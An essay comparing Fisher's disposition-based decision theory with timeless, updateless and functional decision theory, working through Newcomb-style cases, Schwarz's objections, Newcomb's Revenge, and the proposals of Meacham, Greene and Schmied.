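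Tyler replied that Fisher had already dealt with this by putting the critical point before anything determines the contents of the opaque box. He argued that if the prediction is very early, the critical point should be earlier still, because the physical system that eventually produced you also had tendencies to behave in certain ways, which caused yours. He added that such cases have little practical importance.

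Drescher seems to be right about the definition as Fisher wrote it. Fisher's remarks about early critical points concern short scenarios, not one that starts a billion years ago. There was also no natural opportunity back then for your dispositions to be shaped in the normal way. Tyler is really proposing a revision of Fisher's theory.

The revision has a cost. In Drescher's case, an early state of the universe causes both the prediction and your disposition. In the smoking case, a gene causes both the cancer and the disposition to smoke. The causal structure is the same. So what happens if we put the critical point before the common cause in each case? It depends on what we allow to vary:

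- **Only the disposition.** Giving you a different disposition leaves the early universe and your genes as they were. You should smoke, but you should also take both boxes, so the earlier date hasn't helped.
- **Whatever produced the disposition.** A universe that was going to produce a one-boxer leads to a full box, so you should take one box. But a person who was going to abstain is also less likely to have the gene. If we compare smokers and abstainers as they normally arise, we get back the figures that EDT seemed to use, −415 for smoking and −125 for abstaining, and you should abstain.

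No date for the critical point therefore gives Tyler both of the verdicts he wants in Drescher's case. Fisher gets both in the original cases because the critical point falls after conception but before the prediction.

TDT and UDT can separate the two cases without using dates. Drescher's predictor has to work out what you will decide, so the prediction depends on the same computation as your choice, whereas the gene causes cancer without any such computation. In Dai's terms, the program for the first universe uses S, or something equivalent to it, to fill the box, while the part of the second program that gives people cancer depends only on their genes. If the predictor only looked for a gene that one-boxers tend to have, this difference would disappear and the two cases would deserve the same treatment.

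### Which theory chooses the disposition?

Yudkowsky thought that DBDT was heading towards TDT but hadn't got there. Ranking dispositions already requires a decision theory. He asked why one should stop at one step and not also assess dispositions to choose disposition-choosing algorithms. If the theory used to rank them is CDT, Drescher's problem remains, while if it is TDT, one can choose acts directly and doesn't need dispositions.

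Tyler answered the regress objection by arguing that, in an agent able to change itself, a disposition to acquire a disposition is just another disposition, since all that matters is what the agent ends up doing. This seems correct. Every theory also has to start with some way of ranking options, and Dai's agent ranks outputs by expected utility. But Tyler's answer doesn't address the other half of the objection, which is that Fisher ranks dispositions by their causal consequences, so his theory fails when the prediction is made early enough.

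Commenters also discussed a causal decision theorist that can rewrite its own code at 7:00, after Omega has read the code at 6:59. One commenter suggested that Omega would foresee the change and fill the box. The reply was that the agent gains nothing by becoming a one-boxer in this case, because its decision at 7:00 can't affect what Omega did at 6:59. It will therefore write in an exception for predictions made before 7:00 and collect the extra $1,000.

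This is a good objection to the idea that causal agents will turn themselves into one-boxers. It is less damaging to Fisher's theory, which places the critical point in an ordinary Newcomb's problem before Omega reads anything.

### Acting on it when the time comes

One commenter also objected that having cultivated a disposition doesn't give you a reason to act on it. Unless cultivating it removes the later choice, you still need a reason when you face the boxes, and the commenter questioned why that reason should depend on what you did before. The commenter allowed that Fisher might be defining rationality rather than describing how to build an agent that would follow through.

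Tyler replied that a disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, so someone who breaks promises when it matters was never disposed to keep them. That may be true, but it describes the person without giving them a reason to keep their promises.

UDT has a more direct answer, because the agent doesn't need to have cultivated a disposition. When it chooses, it works out which response is best by its prior, and that calculation is its reason. But one can still object, as before, that an agent who knows the coin landed heads has no reason to care how things looked before the toss. UDT specifies exactly what to calculate without showing that someone who cares only about the money still available should follow the result.

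### How exact does a decision theory have to be?

Tyler raised Fisher's paper again in a later discussion. One commenter thought that DBDT and TDT would probably recommend the same human decisions, but that TDT was easier to program because "disposition" is vague. Another complained that DBDT doesn't make decisions at all, because Fisher gives only informal guidance on where to put the critical point.

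Tyler considered this appropriate for an agent with limited resources. An agent that can ignore everything before a certain date has less to think about. Yudkowsky's agent would have to search all of space and time for processes correlated with its own, which Tyler likened to putting the critical point at the beginning of time.

Dai's theory is also unfinished. It relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate what would follow from each output, and he calls how to handle this uncertainty an open problem. He also leaves open how to translate human preferences about the world into preferences about programs. But the missing subroutine concerns how to calculate the best output, whereas two people applying Fisher's theory may disagree about the critical point even if they can calculate everything. In counterfactual mugging, that disagreement is enough to change the verdict.

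### Chappell's objection

The philosopher Richard Chappell took the causal theorist's side on LessWrong in 2010, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, where he argued against Gauthier and Yudkowsky by name. Yudkowsky had argued that a rational agent should never envy someone else's mere choice. In his example, Rachel takes both boxes and envies Irene, who took one and got the million. Yudkowsky thinks Rachel should have taken one box too, since she could have.

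Chappell denies that Rachel envies Irene's *choice*. In his view, she would like to have had a one-boxer's disposition when the predictor examined her, and then to have surprised everyone by taking both boxes, which would have brought her $1,001,000. He concludes that a disposition can be desirable without making it rational to act on it.

One reply used the case of a driver who finds you stranded in a desert and will rescue you only if he expects you to pay him $100 in town. Suppose someone asks you online today what you would do. If you say you would refuse, the driver may look you up and leave you there. If you say you would pay but plan not to, you are lying, so you can get the benefit of the disposition without performing the act only if you deceive people successfully. A critic of TDT answered that anyone who wouldn't want to pay their rescuer should find it easy to lie to strangers,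 and that under ordinary decision theory, concern for one's reputation is already a reason to be honest.

Other commenters objected that TDT and UDT are meant for situations where the world responds only to what you would do, not to how you reason. This restriction excludes Chappell's demon who tortures rational people, as it did for Fisher, but it doesn't exclude the case of Joe, who learns to ignore threats and dies when his neighbour threatens him by mistake. If such mistakes are rare enough, ignoring threats is the best policy by Joe's prior, so under UDT he should ignore this one too.

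Chappell's objection therefore applies to Dai as much as to Fisher. It has less force if one starts by asking, as Dai does, what the program S should be. A programmer can't write an S that ignores every threat and also gives in to this one, and if the neighbour can read the code, an exception for mistaken threats may invite more of them. But Chappell is asking what Joe, a man already facing a neighbour with a bomb, should do.

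## Functional decision theory and the philosophers' comparison with Fisher, 2017 to 2026

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented a successor to TDT and UDT in the paper *Functional Decision Theory*. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent considers each act it could choose and supposes that its decision function outputs that act for the problem it faces. It then works out what the world would be like, given that the output would be the same wherever else something computes that function, whether in a predictor's model, a twin or a stranger who follows FDT. The agent chooses the act with the best expected result.

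In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even when you can see the million in the large box. If FDT recommended taking both boxes, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the large box empty.

### Schwarz's referee report

Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and published parts of his report in 2018. He had recommended letting them resubmit after major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round and the editors rejected it. He complained, among other things, that FDT closely resembles Fisher's and Gauthier's theories, which were also motivated by cases like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma with a twin. The paper mentioned neither theory, and he asked for an explanation of how FDT relates to them.

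The preprint Yudkowsky and Soares posted online does list Gauthier among people who had explored similar ideas, along with Meacham, Dai and Drescher, so Schwarz may have read a different version. Fisher isn't on that list. Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, found Schwarz's arguments against FDT itself unpersuasive, but later guessed that the complaints about neglected literature were "completely legitimate".

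Blackmail illustrates the resemblance between FDT and DBDT. Suppose exposure would cost you the equivalent of $100,000, and a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people demands $1 for silence. She approaches only those she expects to pay. Under both theories you should refuse, provided that she rarely approaches refusers by mistake. If she always approaches payers, refusing is better in advance only if she approaches fewer than one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay the dollar, since you are already facing the blackmailer and never having met her isn't one of your options.

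### Your own disposition, or a function you share

Schwarz is more sympathetic to part of the reasoning, agreeing that it makes sense to count the effects of an agent's own decision-making dispositions, as an engineer would when choosing a decision rule for an agent's whole life. This is close to what Fisher does. But FDT goes further, because the agent supposes that FDT *in general* recommends an act, and other people may follow FDT too.

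Schwarz's example, Procreation, separates the two. You are deciding whether to have children and know that having them would make you miserable. You also have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, you might well not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children.

To put numbers on it, let a contented childless life be worth 100, a miserable life as a parent 60, and never existing 0. Suppose there is an 80% chance that your father would have had no children if FDT had recommended against it. The values under FDT are:

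- Have children: 60
- Have none: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100 = 20

Fisher's paper predates this case, so his verdict here is a reconstruction. Because you had no natural opportunity to shape your dispositions before you were born, the critical point comes after your birth, when you exist whichever disposition you acquire. A disposition to remain childless is worth 100 and a disposition to have children 60, so under DBDT you shouldn't have children. Moving the critical point earlier wouldn't change your father's choice, because giving you a different disposition doesn't change his.

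The feature of FDT that causes trouble in Procreation, where Fisher's theory seems clearly better, also makes the twin case easy. A clone who computes the same function will do whatever you do, so under FDT you should cooperate. Fisher's theory seems to recommend cooperation only if a common cause, such as a shared upbringing, could have disposed both of you differently after the critical point. If two people think alike by pure coincidence, FDT still favours cooperation, but DBDT apparently doesn't. Anyone who accepts FDT's answer about the clone but rejects its answer about the father has to explain why the clone's computation matters and the father's doesn't.

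A reader of Schwarz's blog replied that Procreation is inconsistent. If your father had children because he reasoned as you do, and his father did the same, the chain must have begun with an ancestor whose existence didn't depend on a parent following FDT. That ancestor had no reason to accept a miserable life and would have stayed childless, so the family would never have started. Schwarz answered that he meant his cases to allow for exceptions, which makes them possible. He added that he couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation. This seems right if we compare only people who exist. A defender of FDT could count never having been born as a loss, but would then need to explain how someone who never exists can lose anything.

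### Supposing something mathematically false

Extending the supposition to clones and fathers also makes FDT harder to state. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the product of 123 and 456. If FDT outputs "take one box" in Newcomb's problem, an agent who asks what would happen if FDT output "take both boxes" is supposing something mathematically false.

Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, where they assume something false and derive an absurdity. But in such proofs, anything that follows from the assumption counts as true under it, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and, Schwarz adds, a round square. FDT therefore needs another way to reason about impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that finding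 one is their main open question.

Schwarz asks why functional decision theory doesn't instead have the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." That could easily have been true, since there are possible agents who choose A. It is also very close to what the agent supposes in Fisher's theory. Fisher has the advantage here because "what if I had been disposed to take one box?" is a question about psychology and needs no new mathematics.

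Schwarz guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares had a reason for their choice, though he couldn't find it in the paper. Yudkowsky's example of two calculators suggests one. If the calculator on Mars had been of the kind that displays 56,089, the cause could have been a fault in its wiring, and the one on Venus would then still show 56,088. Both displays would change only if the product itself were different. Likewise, if you had been the kind of person who stays silent, a predictor who examined you would have noticed, but it doesn't follow that your clone would have been that kind of person too. So Schwarz's simpler supposition works in Newcomb's problem, but it leads to cooperation between twins only if we add an assumption about what made them alike.

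He also asks whether, when we imagine FDT giving a different output for one problem, we keep its outputs for other problems fixed. If we don't, an agent could choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation. This matters when people respond to how you would behave in a problem other than the one you are in.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz built such a case in 2022 with Newcomb's Revenge, where the million goes to people who would take both boxes in the *original* problem.

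One commenter wondered whether an FDT agent could bind itself to take one box in the original problem and two in the Revenge. It could, and Schwarz agrees that one-boxers would do this, but it doesn't help them. The demon pays the million only to agents who would take two boxes in the original problem.

The case challenges the claim that you would do better as a one-boxer. That claim seems obvious if the two dispositions matter only in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers get rich, but Schwarz sees no reason to assume that they matter only there. We don't know which of the two demons we are more likely to meet, so we can't say which disposition is better.

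Defenders of FDT may call the Revenge unfair. According to Schwarz, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim of superior performance to problems in which the outcome depends only on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior in the dilemma at hand". The original problem meets this condition and the Revenge doesn't, because its payoff depends on behaviour in another dilemma. So the two cases differ, although Schwarz calls them completely analogous. But the Revenge is still relevant to which disposition you should want, because losing a million dollars in another dilemma is still a loss. Causal decision theorists can also call the original unfair, since its outcome depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can no longer control.

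A better reply is the commenter's point that everyday trust has the structure of Newcomb's problem, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. The stakes matter as well as the frequency. Suppose being trustworthy earns someone an extra $1,000 a month for fifty years, or $600,000. One certain meeting with the Revenge demon would cost a one-boxer more than that, an average of $980,000 at 99% accuracy. But if the chance of ever meeting the demon is one in a million, the expected loss is 98 cents. On any realistic numbers, the trustworthy disposition earns far more than it loses.

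Schwarz grants that problems like Newcomb's might be common if people cared only about money or years in prison. But he answers, as he does for the twin and the blackmailer, that real people care about more than that. Someone who values integrity can keep a promise because they want to, and causal decision theory endorses this. The success of honest people therefore doesn't show that anyone should give up the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem when they care nothing about the predictor.

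This seems a fair limit on the reply. Everyday trust shows that people benefit from having a certain kind of character, and Fisher can use that to defend his general approach. But someone could be thoroughly honest with friends and still take both boxes from a demon, so everyday trust supports one-boxing only if the same disposition governs both kinds of choice.

### Two published relatives

Fisher's theory stayed in manuscript, but philosophers have published theories with a similar aim. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham describes a rule under which you do what you would have wanted to bind yourself to do. You needn't have made any actual commitment. You compare "comprehensive strategies", each of which assigns an act to every decision problem you might face, and judge them by your initial beliefs and values. The value of a strategy S is

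CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic(w : S) is your initial probability for w on the supposition that you follow S, and iu(w) is the initial utility of w. Meacham calls this cohesive expected utility. One can read the colon causally or evidentially, so the formula gives a family of theories.

Meacham introduced it to show that a decision rule can help agents avoid certain disasters even if they cannot bind themselves. In one example, Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, the first worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on. If she eats infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so under both CDT and EDT she takes them all and ends up with −9. A strategy of stopping after 100 pieces gives her nearly 1. This example involves no predictor, so the case for choosing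 strategies doesn't rest entirely on examples that do.

The formula is very close to Dai's updateless theory. Meacham also answers the objection that you should act on what you believe now. Strategies take your current beliefs as an input, so what you have learned affects which act you perform, but not which strategy counts as best. If the objection is that the act isn't reasonable by your current beliefs, Meacham replies that this objection assumes the standard theory of what is reasonable.

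Greene finds a problem with the causal version. Suppose a nearly perfect predictor made its prediction at noon on July 1, 2017. Judged by the beliefs you would have with no evidence at all, are you located before or after that moment? If before, a one-boxing strategy can bring you the million. If after, it only costs you $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better when

P(before) × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

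so you need a probability above 0.001 of being early enough, and it is hard to say what probability someone without any evidence should assign. The evidential version avoids this, but Greene thinks it gives the wrong answer in the smoking case. Meacham had seemed to do without a critical point, and on the causal reading the question of dates comes back. Greene suggests that FDT might solve the problem, since its suppositions concern the output of a function and not a moment in time.

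Greene calls such theories "success-first" and proposes to test them with experiments that vary an agent's decision theory and not just the act. Such an experiment begins when an agent could adopt a theory, which is very like Fisher's critical point, although Greene doesn't discuss Fisher. Greene holds that if a predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, we would be testing whatever produces agents, and not the agents' rationality. This is a principled way to accept the verdict that Drescher thought embarrassing for Fisher.

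Greene also excludes experiments that reward or punish agents for the theory they hold, such as one in which a demon kills everyone who follows CDT. Newcomb's Revenge seems to be allowed under this rule, because its demon responds to what people would do, not to their reasons for doing it. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every legitimate experiment, which fits what Schwarz concluded from Newcomb's Revenge.

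| | What you compare | From what standpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher | Your possible dispositions | The critical point |
| Meacham | Strategies for every decision problem | Your initial beliefs |
| Greene | Decision theories | When you could adopt one |
| FDT | Outputs of your decision function | No particular date |

### What to do, and what to have committed to

Much of the recent argument concerns a case by the philosopher Will MacAskill. Elias Schmied gives a modified version in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two transparent boxes. The right one will cover your living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left one holds a bomb that will burn you to death. Omega, a predictor now long dead, would have left that box empty if it had predicted that you would take it even on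 seeing a bomb inside. Omega errs once in a trillion trillion predictions.

Under FDT you should take the bomb. If you commit in advance to the right box, you will almost certainly have to clean, whereas if you commit to the left one, you will almost certainly find it empty. Even if burning to death is a billion times worse than cleaning, the expected harm from committing to the left box is only a quadrillionth of the harm of cleaning. But you can see the bomb, and MacAskill regards FDT's recommendation to take it as a decisive objection to the theory.

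As a compromise, Schmied proposes that decision theory remain the study of which choices are rational, and that a separate "commitment theory" study which choices it is good to have bound yourself to. Nearly everyone agrees that you should commit not to pay a blackmailer if you can do so before the threat is made. Schmied suggests committing now, once and for all, to whatever it would have been good to commit to. Someone who has really done this will take the bomb without having to believe that dying is the rational choice, much as a person of honour might die for a promise.

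Schmied holds that this gives the same practical advice as FDT, but that is true only for people who have made the commitment. If you had never thought about the問題 before seeing the bomb, you would have no commitment to keep, whereas FDT's verdict doesn't depend on your history. Predictions made before you committed raise the same difficulty, though Schmied thinks it hardly matters in practice because nobody has been predicting people closely enough. He also describes the general commitment as good by definition. That seems too strong given Newcomb's Revenge, since whether a commitment benefits you depends on which demons there are.

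Schmied doesn't ultimately accept this framing and offers it mainly to make FDT's advice easier to accept. Under the LessWrong version of *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a commenter who appears to be Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational". The commenter argued that we should rule out the simpler view that one should always do what is rational before accepting that people ought to make their future selves irrational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two sides, one for choices and one for commitments. The commenter worried that compromising to win people over would leave the concept more confused.

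The objection has substance. If a theory requires you to become someone who will refuse on Monday, and then to pay on Tuesday, your decisions work against each other. We normally think of an agent as someone whose decisions serve a common purpose, so it is reasonable to want consistent advice over time. On the other side, the person looking at the bomb has two options, one of which is to live, and isn't choosing a policy for all the people who might have stood there.

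Some defenders of FDT answer that you can't be sure you are that person. You may be a simulation that Omega is running to make its prediction, in which case taking the left box saves the real you some cleaning. Schwarz replied to a similar argument about blackmail that he is sure he is the real version of himself. In Schmied's version Omega needn't simulate anyone, so the argument is weak there. The defender then has to say that you should follow the policy even if you know you are the one unlucky person it harms.

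Schmied also mentions Fisher, but admits to not having fully read the academic papers. Schmied worries that judging dispositions still fails in counterfactual mugging if something like a fixed mathematical fact settles the toss. Once you know the result, you know the other outcome was never possible, so no disposition could have profited from it. Whether this defeats Fisher depends on how he ranks dispositions, which his definition leaves open. If he ranks them by what you knew at the critical point, the other outcome still had a 50% chance and you should pay.

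Fisher's theory has the same problem with dates in the bomb case as in counterfactual mugging. Omega is "long since dead", so the critical point probably falls after the prediction, and the theory recommends taking the right box. If Omega had made its prediction on the afternoon of the choice, the theory would recommend taking the bomb. It is hard to understand why the delay should matter when you can see the bomb in either case.
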